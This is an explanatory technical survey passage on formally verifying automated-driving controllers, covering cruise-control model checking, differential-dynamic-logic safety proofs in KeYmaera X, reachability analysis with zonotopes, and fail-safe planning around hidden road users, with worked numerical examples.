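Nenchev and colleagues attribute the results largely to the information each controller uses. The proportional controller uses the gap and the car's own speed, and the Intelligent Driver Model adds the lead car's speed. Only the predictive controller also uses the lead car's acceleration, and its optimisation includes the limits in the specification. The neural network did not receive the lead car's acceleration, so the comparison cannot show whether learning made it less safe.

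A controller fails this check as soon as it can no longer guarantee the minimum gap, so a failure does not necessarily mean a crash. A controller that passes can still crash, because the specification allows a gap of 16 metres at 20 m/s, which is too short if the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², four times the assumed limit. The check also assumes perfect perception.

The predictive controller's success is hard to reconcile with its published formula. The controller plans one second ahead. If its car is travelling at 130 km/h, 170 metres behind a car moving at 1 km/h, nothing in the formula makes it brake within that second. But it needs about 163 metres to slow down, so it has to start braking almost at once. Either the tested program or the safe set must differ from the published description. The result is therefore evidence about only the tested program, and another predictive controller might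 not pass.

An implementation proof also depends on the car. In *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, Nenchev (2025) modelled three vehicle configurations in which commands take effect after 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres during the shortest delay and 14.4 metres during the longest. Each configuration has its own safe set, and the same cruise control software needs a separate check for each.

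Nenchev and colleagues did not test pure pursuit. The closest evidence comes from Jäger and colleagues' work on the delivery robot, where the computed safe region held in simulation but not always on the physical robot.

### The Intelligent Driver Model was made to simulate traffic

The Intelligent Driver Model is a common reference controller, but Treiber and colleagues designed it to reproduce traffic jams. It computes a car's acceleration as

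*a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s**/*s*)²], with *s** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and Δ*v* the closing speed. The desired gap *s** is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in the desired time gap *T*, and an extra distance when it is catching up with the car ahead. The parameters *a* and *b* are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate.

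Treiber and colleagues argue that the model is collision-free because it brakes strongly in emergencies. Its braking grows without limit as the gap shrinks, because (*s**/*s*)² does. Real brakes have a limit, so the argument does not carry over to a real car. For example, with the parameters of Nenchev and colleagues, the formula gives braking of at least 8.3 m/s² for a car at 20 m/s that is 16 metres behind an equally fast car, but their ego car can brake at only 4 m/s².

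The formula can also make a car reverse. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* (2021) shows that the equations must be changed to prevent negative speeds. Suppose a car has stopped 1.5 metres behind another, with *s*₀ at 2 metres and *a* at 2 m/s². The formula gives an acceleration of −1.6 m/s², so the stationary car starts to move backwards.

*Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) reports simulations in which the model generally kept its minimum spacing, but cars moved backwards as they came to a stop and braked much earlier than human drivers would. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) adds that the model leaves out human factors and differences between drivers. The simulations are good evidence about ordinary traffic but weak evidence about the rare emergencies that a model checker searches for.

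However, the failure that Nenchev and colleagues found may not apply to the original model. Their published formula has the current gap in place of *s*₀ and a desired distance in place of *s*. In the 16-metre example it gives braking of only 2.4 m/s², and the braking increases as the gap grows. This may be only a misprint, but if the tested program used the same formula, its failure is not evidence against the model of Treiber and colleagues.

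### What still favours a hand-built controller

A simple controller needs few inputs. The proportional cruise controller uses two measurements, whereas a network that drives from camera images takes thousands of pixel values. Fewer inputs mean fewer sensors that can fail and fewer situations to check. But the cruise control results suggest that a controller can have too few inputs.

Hand-built logic is also easier to repair. When a check fails, an engineer can find the term that produced too little braking or steering and change it, as with the Stanley controller. For a neural network, Nenchev and colleagues suggest using the failed cases to find gaps in the training data. The engineer then has to retrain the network and recheck all of its behaviour, because retraining can change how it responds in other situations.

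Hand-built controllers are also usually easier to verify. The bounded model checker checked 5,521 lines of conventional code in about six minutes but could not check a network of 30 neurons in an hour. A fallback that only brakes is even easier to verify, because none of its decisions depend on comfort or progress. The two-car proof by Loos and colleagues already covers such a fallback if the car starts at a safe distance and its brakes deliver at least the assumed force.

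## How is an overapproximate driving model written and proved safe?

The cruise control rule that Loos and colleagues proved safe in 2011 lets a following car choose its acceleration freely only if it has room to accelerate at full throttle until its next decision. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues proved a less demanding rule safe for two cars on a straight, single-lane road. Their rule checks the acceleration the controller has chosen, so a car holding its speed may follow more closely. They wrote their model as a short program in differential dynamic logic, the formal language that Loos and colleagues also used.

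### Programs that describe many runs

Programs in differential dynamic logic, called *hybrid programs*, combine computer steps with differential equations, which describe motion by its rate of change. A hybrid program describes a set of possible runs, unlike an ordinary program, which does one thing for each input. This lets engineers include everything that a car and the traffic around it might do.

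| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := θ` | Set *x* to the value of *θ* |
| `x := *` | Set *x* to any real number |
| `?ψ` | Continue if *ψ* is true, otherwise discard the run |
| `x′ = θ & ψ` | Let *x* change at the rate *θ* for any length of time, as long as *ψ* stays true |
| `α ; β` | Run *α*, then *β* |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either *α* or *β* |
| `α*` | Run *α* any number of times, including zero |
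| `[α]φ` | *φ* is true after every run of *α* |

Prebet and colleagues introduce the notation with a toy car that can change its velocity *v* instantly and has to stay at a positive position *p*. Its controller makes a new choice at least every *T* seconds:

`v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0); t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}`

The controller picks any velocity, and the test discards the runs in which that velocity could take the car to zero or below within *T* seconds. If the car is at 10 metres and *T* is one second, −9 m/s passes and −12 m/s does not. The velocities that pass form the control envelope. The clock *t* then stops the motion after *T* seconds at the latest. With this program as *α*, the safety claim is

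`T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [α*] p > 0`.

In words, if the car starts at a positive position, its position is still positive after any number of rounds. Because the motion may stop at any moment, the claim also covers every moment between two decisions.

If a test discards all runs, *φ* holds "after every run" only because no run is left that could violate it, so the formula is true but useless. A sensible model always leaves the controller at least one choice and lets time continue. The toy car, for example, can always choose a velocity of zero.

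### The highway model

In the model of Prebet and colleagues, each car is a point with a position *x* and a speed *v*. The subscript *e* stands for the ego car and *o* for the other car. Both cars have length *L*, so they collide if their positions are less than *L* apart. Neither car can reverse or exceed the top speed *V*. The maximum acceleration is *A*, the maximum braking is *B*, and *b* is the weakest braking the ego car's brakes deliver on demand. *B* and *b* are positive numbers, although the ego car's chosen acceleration *a*_e is negative when it brakes.

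The whole model is a loop:

```
( the other car picks an acceleration;
  ( the ego car picks an acceleration  ∪  ?(t < t_e + T) );
  correct the acceleration of a car at zero or top speed;
  both cars move )*
```

In each round, the other car's acceleration can take any value between −*B* and *A*. The model has no reaction time, so in some runs the car switches between full throttle and full braking a hundred times a second. No real driver does this, but the runs also include the behavior of every real driver who stays within the two limits.

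The ego car then picks a new acceleration or skips the decision. It may skip only if fewer than *T* seconds have passed since its last decision, at time *t*_e. The proof therefore covers a controller that reacts after 0.1 seconds in one round and 0.9 seconds in the next.

When the ego car picks an acceleration, it may at first choose any value between −*B* and *A*. This free choice can stand for the output of a neural network, a formula or a random number generator. The model then checks the choice against a safety condition, and if it fails, a fallback brakes at some rate between *b* and *B*. The rate can differ from one decision to the next, as it might on a road with wet patches. Since *b* is never larger than *B*, the fallback always has a braking rate available.

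The correction step sets the acceleration of stopped cars to zero so that time can continue in the model. Without it, a run would end as soon as a braking car stopped, because the motion equations exclude negative speeds, and the model would leave out everything that happens afterwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a KeYmaera X study of a similar driving rule, gives stopped cars the option of zero acceleration for the same reason.

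Engineers can also widen a model by adding a disturbance, such as wind or a slope. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer add an unknown value *d* to the acceleration of a car approaching a stationary obstacle, and assume only that *d* stays within fixed bounds. If the brakes decelerate the car at 5 m/s² and the disturbance can reduce that by 1 m/s², a car at 30 m/s can need 112.5 metres to stop instead of 90. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety proof has to include unlikely disturbances because they can still occur on a long drive. A disturbance with an independent 5 per cent chance in each control cycle has a 99.4 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 100 cycles.

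### Deriving the safe gap

When the ego car is behind, the worst case is that the other car brakes as hard as possible and stops at *x*_o + *v*_o²/2*B*. If it brakes less, it stops further along the road and leaves the ego car more room.

The safety condition requires that the cars are at least *L* apart now and that their stopping points are more than *L* apart. Comparing the stopping points alone is not enough, because a fast car directly behind a slow one may have a stopping point ahead of the slow car's that it could reach only by driving through the slow car.

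The ego car's own stopping point depends on the acceleration it has chosen and on when it can choose again. If it brakes at *b* or harder, the condition is

*x*_e + *v*_e²/2*b* + *L* < *x*_o + *v*_o²/2*B*.

The formula uses *b* even when the car is braking harder, because the next decision may come almost immediately and the brakes may then deliver only *b*. A car at 30 m/s that keeps braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56.25 metres, but with *b* at 5 m/s² the condition reserves 90 metres.

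A car may also brake more gently than *b* and still stop before its next decision. It then stays stopped, so the condition uses its actual stopping distance, *v*_e² divided by twice its braking rate. Selvaraj and colleagues added the same case to correct their braking rule.

In all other cases the car is still moving when the next decision is due. By then it has covered up to

*d* = *v*_e*T* + *a*_e*T*²/2

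and its speed is *v*_e + *a*_e*T*. From that speed it needs (*v*_e + *a*_e*T*)²/2*b* to stop, which equals *v*_e²/2*b* + (*a*_e/*b*)*d*. Adding the distance *d* itself gives the condition

*x*_e + *v*_e²/2*b* + (*a*_e/*b* + 1)(*v*_e*T* + *a*_e*T*²/2) + *L* < *x*_o + *v*_o²/2*B*.

The formula assumes that the decision comes as late as possible, because a car that brakes at less than *b* loses more room the longer it waits.

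Apart from the car length, this condition at full acceleration is the one Loos and colleagues set for a free choice. It also matches the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. According to *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta*, the specification Prebet and colleagues worked from suggests RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition on the state and a *proper response*, a manoeuvre that avoids a collision from every state meeting that condition. For a following car, the proper response is to brake.

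*Slow Down, Move Over* also proves in KeYmaera X that the RSS distance cannot be any shorter, because a crash becomes possible if the cars start even slightly closer together than the formula requires. Any conservatism in the rule therefore comes from the behaviour that the model allows rather than from the formula.

### A worked example

Both cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the ego car decides at least once a second. The lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s², but the ego car can rely on braking at only 5 m/s². The table gives the gap each choice requires, and adds a narrower model in which the ego car can also rely on 8 m/s². The gaps run from front bumper to front bumper, so they include one car length.

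| Ego car's choice | Gap must exceed, own brakes sure of 5 m/s² (m) | Gap must exceed, own brakes sure of 8 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 38.75 | 5 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 50.15 | 22.81 |
| Hold speed | 68.75 | 35 |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 103.75 | 57.81 |

In the wider model, a car that holds its speed needs a gap of 68.75 metres, made up of 30 metres for the reaction time, 5 metres for the car's length and 33.75 metres for the difference between the two cars' braking distances (90 minus 56.25). At a gap of 80 metres, the ego car may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate at 5 m/s². The older rule would make it brake at that gap, because it always reserves room for full acceleration.

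### A proof for trips of any length

The theorem of Prebet and colleagues for an ego car that starts behind is

*x*_e + *L* ≤ *x*_o ∧ *x*_e + *v*_e²/2*b* + *L* < *x*_o + *v*_o²/2*B* ∧ *t*_e = *t* − *T* → [model] *x*_e + *L* ≤ *x*_o.

The speeds, accelerations and constants must also be within their stated limits. The cars must start at least one length apart, with enough room for the fallback to stop the ego car in time. In the example, the starting gap must be more than 38.75 metres. With a smaller gap, no controller could prevent a crash if the lead car braked at 8 m/s² and the ego car's brakes delivered only 5 m/s². The final condition, *t*_e = *t* − *T*, sets the most recent decision exactly *T* seconds in the past, so the ego car's controller has to run at once. Without it, the car might start out accelerating and continue for up to a second before the first check.

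The proof uses an invariant to cover trips of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* sets out the rule for loops. The invariant must be true at the start, it must imply that the cars have not collided, and one round of the loop must preserve it. If all three conditions hold, the cars have not collided after any number of rounds.

Prebet and colleagues obtained their invariant from the safety condition by replacing *T* with *T* + *t*_e − *t*, the time left until the next decision is due. Right after a decision, the time left is *T*, and the invariant is the condition the controller has just checked. When no time is left, the reaction term disappears, and the invariant guarantees that braking at *b* is still enough. The fallback is therefore available at the next decision, and the next round starts from a safe state.

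Suppose the ego car holds its speed at a gap of 70 metres, and the lead car immediately brakes at 8 m/s². In the table, the room needed is the ego car's stopping distance from its current position, including the distance it travels during the remaining reaction time, plus one car length. The room available is the distance from that same position to the point where the lead car stops.

| Time since the decision (s) | Gap (m) | Lead car's speed (m/s) | Room needed (m) | Room available (m) |
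|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 125 | 126.25 |
| 0.4 | 69.36 | 26.8 | 113 | 114.25 |
| 1 | 66 | 22 | 95 | 96.25 |

The margin stays at 1.25 metres throughout. After one second, holding speed would violate the condition, so the ego car brakes. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops six seconds later, 1.25 metres behind the lead car's rear bumper. If the lead car brakes more gently at any point, the margin grows.

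A second theorem covers an ego car that drives in front, where the danger comes from behind and the fallback is to accelerate away. Prebet and colleagues reuse the first argument by describing both cars as seen by an observer travelling at the top speed *V*. To this observer, a car that accelerates to *V* appears to slow to a stop. Suppose *V* is 40 m/s, the ego car travels at 20 m/s, the car behind travels at 30 m/s, and both accelerate at 5 m/s². The car behind gains 30 metres before both reach top speed, so with a car length of 5 metres, the starting gap has to exceed 35 metres.

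### What the wider model costs

If every car in a lane travels at 30 m/s with the minimum gap of 68.75 metres, about 1,570 cars pass a given point each hour. With the narrower model's 35-metre gap, about 3,090 do. Uncertainty about the ego car's brakes therefore roughly halves the lane's capacity, even if every car could in fact brake at 8 m/s².

The extra gap needed to cover the difference in braking grows with the square of the speed, from 8.4 metres at 15 m/s to 33.75 metres at 30 m/s. It also depends on how wide a braking range the engineers choose. For their neural network experiments, Prebet and colleagues set the strongest braking to 5 m/s² and the guaranteed braking to either 3 or 5 m/s². A car that holds its speed at 30 m/s needs a total gap of 95 metres with the lower value and 35 metres with the higher one.

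The narrower model is dangerous if it is wrong. Suppose the ego car follows at just over 35 metres because its engineers assumed it could brake at 8 m/s², but it can brake at only 5 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² right after the ego car decides to hold its speed, the cars collide about 3.3 seconds later at a closing speed of almost 15 m/s, or 53 km/h.

Better evidence about the car can recover some of the lost capacity without this risk. If brake tests support a guaranteed braking rate of 6.5 m/s² instead of 5, the gap for holding speed falls to 48 metres and capacity rises to about 2,250 cars an hour. Halving the reaction time to 0.5 seconds instead gives a gap of 53.75 metres and about 2,010 cars an hour. In either case, engineers have to show that the new number holds for every car and road surface the guarantee is meant to cover.

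### How a computer checks the proof

The proof treats *b*, *B*, *T*, *L* and the other constants as symbols, so changing their values doesn't require a new proof. KeYmaera X checks the theorem for the car behind in 14.7 seconds and 21,068 steps. It takes another 21.4 seconds to check a supporting proof that the cars' motion preserves the invariant. These times are for running a finished proof. Finding one takes much longer, because no algorithm can decide every statement of this kind. As Fulton and Platzer explain, people have to supply some of the steps, and the invariant is often the hardest to find.

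An error in the theorem prover could still make a false theorem look proved. To reduce this risk, the developers of KeYmaera X put all the reasoning on which correctness depends in a core of about 1,700 lines, according to the *KeYmaera X* page on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. The rest of the software can suggest proof steps, but the core has to accept each one. This also makes it reasonable to let a language model look for proofs, since a bad suggestion wastes time but does not produce a false theorem. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes such a system and its use on five case studies.

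The theorem covers a family of controllers, and engineers still have to show that their own controller belongs to it. They can do this by proving a *refinement*, which means that the general model can reach every state the specific controller can reach. *Slow Down, Move Over* does this for a simple program that picks the same accelerations every time, and then translates such programs into Python. The translation proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment. For a neural network, engineers can instead derive a runtime monitor from the safety proof.

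### What the proof leaves out

The highway model has no steering. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, shows what it takes to add it. Autoware is open-source software for automated driving, and Ishii modelled the part that follows a planned path. The usual equations for a steered car contain sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii avoided them by describing how the next target point moves relative to the car:

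*x*′ = *v*(*ky* − 1), *y*′ = −*vkx*.

(*x*, *y*) is the position of the target as seen from the car, and *k* is the curvature of the car's path. Autoware computes steering by pure pursuit in this setup, and acceleration by a feedback rule with filters and stored past values. The model replaces these calculations with `k := *` and `a := *`, each followed by a test. It therefore covers any steering and speed control whose values pass the tests, without describing the code in detail.

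Ishii proved that the modelled car can reach the neighbourhood of its target point at roughly the planned speed. In simulation, Autoware came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of the target position and 0.8 m/s of the target speed. The theorem covers path following but not other cars, so it complements the highway theorem without extending it to steering around an obstacle.

Prebet and colleagues also let every new acceleration take effect immediately, without the delays in Nenchev's vehicle configurations. The lead car can exceed its assumed braking limit if it hits a stationary lorry, because the collision stops it much faster than any brakes could. The simulator used to train the network does not match the model exactly either.

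The model also leaves out perception, because it assumes the controller knows the other car's exact position and speed. Engineers can allow for small, bounded errors by increasing the required gap. In the example, if the sensors can overestimate the gap by up to 2 metres and the lead car's speed by up to 1 m/s, the ego car needs about 5.7 metres more. Extra distance does not help if the sensors miss the car altogether. Fulton and Platzer therefore limit their safety proofs to planning and control, and treat guarantees for perception as a separate problem.

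On a road with several lanes, another car can move into the gap ahead of the ego car. Suppose it merges 30 metres ahead at 30 m/s. The theorem requires an initial gap of more than 38.75 metres, so it does not guarantee safety for this new pair of cars, although they will crash only if the new lead car brakes very hard. Oncoming traffic needs another condition, which *Slow Down, Move Over* proves separately. With a one-second reaction time and both acceleration and guaranteed braking at 5 m/s², two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s in the same lane have to start braking at least 310 metres apart.

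The two theorems cannot simply be combined for a car with traffic both ahead and behind, although Prebet and colleagues regard two cars as the core question even for multilane traffic. The ego car's fallback is to brake for a car ahead and to accelerate for a car behind. The model allows the car behind to keep accelerating without ever braking, so if the lead car stopped, the ego car would have no safe action. A proof for a line of cars therefore needs an assumption about the drivers behind, such as the requirement by Loos and colleagues that every car follow the same rules.

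## How do reachable sets extend the guarantee to traffic with several cars?

When the ego car follows another car, the highway theorem of Prebet and colleagues relies on a single worst case, in which the lead car brakes as hard as it can. A road with several lanes has no single worst case, because a car in the next lane may brake, stay alongside or cut in, and which of these is most dangerous depends on what the ego car and the other cars are doing.

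Reachability analysis handles traffic with several cars by computing every place each road user could be during the next few seconds. The ego car may take any path that avoids those places. Engineers prove a theorem before the car drives, but the car repeats the reachability computation throughout the trip, using the traffic its sensors currently detect. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the approach in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

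### Computing everything that could happen

Let *x* be the state of a car, such as its position, speed and heading. The state changes at the rate *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*), where *u* is the control input (steering and acceleration) and *w* is a disturbance such as wind. Engineers know only the limits of these quantities: the starting state lies in a set *X*₀, the input in a set *U* and the disturbance in a set *W*. The *reachable set* at time *t* is

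*R*(*t*) = { *x*(*t*) : *x*(0) ∈ *X*₀, with *u* ∈ *U* and *w* ∈ *W* at every moment up to *t* }.

*U* contains every input that another road user's driver might apply. The plan fixes the ego car's input, so only disturbances and measurement errors enlarge its reachable set.

The computation has to cover whole intervals of time. A car at 30 m/s travels 12 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a program that checked positions only at separate moments could miss a collision in between. The program therefore computes all the states reachable at any moment within an interval, then moves on to the next interval.

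Reachable sets can also be computed backwards, although the driving methods in this section compute them forwards. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, define a backward reachable set as all the states from which a system can arrive at a given target. If the target is a collision, the set contains the states to avoid. But a common way of computing it divides the possible states into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and each obstacle needs its own computation.

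### Enclosing the motion in a simple shape

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute *R*(*t*) exactly. The program instead replaces *f* with a linear function *L* and adds an error set *E* that is large enough to cover the difference:

*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *L*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ⊕ *E*.

The symbol ⊕ means that any element of *E* may be added to the value of *L*. The true motion is then one of the motions the simpler model allows.

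A convenient shape for storing the result is a *zonotope*, the set of all points

*c* + *α*₁*g*₁ + *α*₂*g*₂ + … + *α*ₚ*g*ₚ,

where each factor *α* can take any value from −1 to 1. The vector *c* is the centre, and the vectors *g* are called generators. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and more generators give a shape with more sides. To move a zonotope forward with a linear model, the program only has to transform the centre and each generator.

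Suppose a car travels at a constant 20 m/s. It starts within 0.1 metres of the lane centre and holds a constant heading *θ* within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the lane's direction. Wind can push it sideways at up to 0.1 m/s. Its sideways position *y* changes at the rate

*y*′ = 20 sin *θ* + *w*.

The linear model replaces sin *θ* with *θ*. For angles up to 0.2 radians, the two differ by at most 0.2³/6, or 0.00133, so the error set is ±0.0267 m/s. In half a second, the car moves sideways by 10*θ*, plus up to 0.05 metres from the wind and 0.0133 metres from the error. The possible values of (*y*, *θ*) then lie in the zonotope

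(0, 0) + *α*₁(0.1, 0) + *α*₂(2, 0.2) + *α*₃(0.05, 0) + *α*₄(0.0133, 0).

The four factors stand for the starting position, the heading, the wind and the error. The largest sideways position in this set is 2.163 metres, and the true maximum is 2.137 metres. The set is 2.7 centimetres too wide on each side. Halving the range of headings would cut the error term to an eighth. The second generator also preserves the link between position and heading, so a car far to one side of the lane is pointing that way. A rectangular box around the same points would lose this link.

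A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products and powers of the factors. Suppose the car's speed is now uncertain too, at 20 + 2*α*₁, with a heading of 0.2*α*₂. Under the linear approximation of the sine, it moves sideways in half a second by

0.5 × (20 + 2*α*₁) × 0.2*α*₂ = 2*α*₂ + 0.2*α*₁*α*₂.

An ordinary zonotope cannot store the product *α*₁*α*₂, so the program replaces it with a new independent factor *β*, which gives 2*α*₂ + 0.2*β*. For a car pointing straight along the lane (*α*₂ = 0), the polynomial zonotope correctly gives no sideways movement, but the ordinary one allows up to 0.2 metres either way.

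Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, enclose the motion with a polynomial instead of a linear function. In their sets, the factors *α* stand for the ego car's possible inputs, and the factors *β* stand for disturbances and approximation errors. Because each *α* stands for the same input throughout the computation, the program can work out which inputs might cause a collision, and a safety layer can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

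This precision makes the computation slow. The computation time grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so doubling that number makes it roughly 32 times as long. For their driving tests, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore computed 60 reachable sets in advance and extracted the relevant part of one while the car was driving. They didn't need separate sets for different positions or headings, because a car's equations of motion don't depend on either.

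### Predicting the other road users

Set-based prediction applies the same computation to other road users. In its simplest form, it assumes only that a car's acceleration has a physical limit. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, use a limit of 11.5 m/s² in any direction. After *t* seconds, the car can be at most 11.5*t*²/2 metres from where it would have been at constant velocity. That is 0.92 metres after 0.4 seconds but 23 metres after two seconds. The two-second prediction is a circle 46 metres across, which would cover every lane of most motorways and leave the ego car nowhere to drive.

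Traffic rules make the predicted sets smaller. Wang and Althoff keep only the positions that satisfy three kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physical acceleration | Positions the car could not reach in time |
| Following the lane | Reversing, excessive speed, more acceleration than the engine can deliver, and lanes the car may not use |
| Safe distance | Positions too close to the ego car, for vehicles with a duty to keep their distance |

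If we assume only a limit on acceleration, a car travelling at 30 m/s could be anywhere from 37 to 83 metres further along the road after two seconds. If we also assume it never exceeds 36 m/s, the upper limit falls to about 70 metres.

The safe-distance rule also covers an ego car with traffic both ahead and behind, unlike Prebet and colleagues' two theorems. Wang and Althoff assume that the driver behind keeps a safe distance, so the ego car is free to brake.

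The program predicts each road user separately and combines the results into one forbidden area, so the computation time grows only in proportion to the number of road users. Each road user's reachable set already contains every legal reaction, so the program does not have to model how drivers react to each other. In one example, Wang and Althoff compared this method with a simpler prediction in which cars ahead could only brake hard in their own lanes. Both methods worked for 0.4 seconds, but after one second the simpler one had missed a car that changed lanes.

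*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a road with a no-passing sign to compare two ways of applying traffic rules to reachable sets. The simpler way computes where a car could go and removes the illegal positions. This can leave legal positions that the car could have reached only by breaking the rule earlier. The more exact way tracks the whole path and encloses only legal behaviour, which leaves the ego car more room.

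### A guarantee that depends on other drivers

These assumptions also limit what the guarantee covers. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the result *legal safety*, meaning that the automated car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. A driver who breaks the rules may still hit it. The same condition applies whatever kind of controller makes the plan. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a large language model to make driving decisions, guarantees collision-free driving only for behaviour that fits its traffic rules and modelling assumptions.

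Engineers can relax this condition by dropping a rule once a driver has broken it. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool for research on automated driving, does this separately for each road user. If a car crosses a line it should not cross, its predicted set grows and the ego car has less space to drive in. This helps only once the program detects the violation, when the ego car may already have no safe path left.

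Wang and Althoff tested their safety layer on recorded German motorway traffic, with random actions in place of a trained controller. In each run, the ego car replaced one recorded vehicle, and the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not brake for it. The ego car never caused a collision, but another vehicle caused one in 11.5 per cent of the runs. Real drivers could brake, so this figure does not estimate how often they would hit such a car. It does show that the guarantee still relies on other drivers to avoid some collisions.

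### Keeping a verified way out

Each plan must avoid the predicted sets and end in an *invariably safe* state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. One example is a standstill in a suitable place.

On a motorway, Wang and Althoff use a safe following distance instead. They calculate it with the same kind of braking formula as the cruise control proofs, from the closest position and lowest speed predicted for the car ahead. A car that changes lanes also has to leave enough room for the car behind it in the new lane. Suppose the ego car would arrive there at 30 m/s, and the car behind could be travelling at 35 m/s. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the driver behind reacts in 0.3 seconds, the gap must be at least

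35²/16 − 30²/16 + 0.3 × 35 = 30.8 metres.

If the predicted gap is smaller, the safety layer rejects the lane change.

The car follows much the same routine as in black-box Simplex, but the check covers every behaviour the prediction allows. In each cycle, the program searches for a *fail-safe manoeuvre* that continues from the learned controller's proposed action to an invariably safe state without touching any predicted set. If it cannot verify both the action and the manoeuvre in time, the car follows the manoeuvre stored earlier.

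We can prove by induction that the car always has a fail-safe manoeuvre available:

1. *Start.* The car begins with a verified manoeuvre. If it is parked safely, for example, it can stay there.
2. *The program accepts the proposal.* The car carries it out and arrives where the new manoeuvre begins, so that manoeuvre is available in the next cycle.
3. *The program rejects the proposal or runs out of time.* The car carries out the first part of the old manoeuvre, and the rest of it is available in the next cycle.
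4. *The old manoeuvre ends.* The car is in an invariably safe state, so it can stay stopped or keep following the car ahead at a safe distance.

The old manoeuvre stays valid in step 3 because its prediction covered everything the other road users could legally do, so they are still inside the predicted sets. The argument fails if a driver breaks an assumed rule, if a road user appears from outside the predicted sets, or if the ego car's brakes or steering perform worse than the model allows.

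In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) apply the same argument to robots. Their program checks just one time step of the intended motion, followed by a complete fail-safe manoeuvre, and repeats the check at every step. Checking this often is less restrictive because the robot can start a longer movement before the program has verified all of it.

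The basic method of Kochdumper and colleagues plans 0.8 seconds ahead, replans after 0.4 seconds, and does not require a plan to end in a safe state. It prevented every collision in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, but it guarantees safety only until the current plan ends. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in 0.8 seconds, and needs about 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a separate fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe stop.

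### Road users that the sensors cannot see

The induction argument also has to cover cars and cyclists hidden behind other vehicles, buildings or hills. In February 2024, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery lorry.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, assume that every hidden area might contain a road user. They consider a range of starting positions and speeds for this road user, then predict its movements as they would for a visible one. In simulations of three intersections, their car avoided every collision and still made reasonable progress. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early methods that assumed an endlessly long vehicle might emerge at top speed. Assumptions this cautious can leave the automated car stuck in dense traffic or make its behaviour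 dangerously hard for others to predict.

A program can rule out some hidden road users by using earlier observations. Suppose the ego car's sensors showed half a second ago that the first 20 metres of a side street were empty, and a parked van now blocks the view. If nobody drives faster than 14 m/s there, a hidden car can have advanced at most 7 metres, so it is still at least 13 metres from the junction. Without the earlier observation, the program would have to assume that a car might be about to emerge. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* uses this kind of reasoning to let the car drive more efficiently while keeping its safety guarantee.

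*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) adds a planner that accounts for hidden road users before they force it to brake. The planner considers only plans that leave a safe way to stop if a hidden car appears, and chooses the best of these for the traffic it expects, in which no hidden car appears.

The test simulates a single-lane road over the crest of a hill, where the view ahead shrinks from 50 to 15 metres. The ego car has a target speed of 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.2 seconds. If it travels for one planning cycle before braking, it needs 25.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. To be able to stop within 15 metres, it has to slow to about 11.3 m/s.

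Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner. The version that ignored hidden cars could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. A version with a separate safety filter did stop, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then accelerated quickly until the filter intervened again. The new planner slowed down early and did not need the filter. The test had only one lane and assumed the sensors detect everything in their line of sight, so it shows the idea works in principle but not how well it would work at a busy junction.

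### How reachability compares with theorem proving

| | Theorem proving | Reachability while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | A trip of any length | A few seconds, or indefinitely if every plan ends in an invariably safe state |
| Road users | Those in the model, such as two cars or a line of cars that follow the same rules | Any number detected, plus possible hidden ones |
| Work while driving | Checking a formula | Computing new sets for every plan |
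| Tightness | Depends mainly on the limits built into the model | Uses the current traffic, but adds approximation errors |

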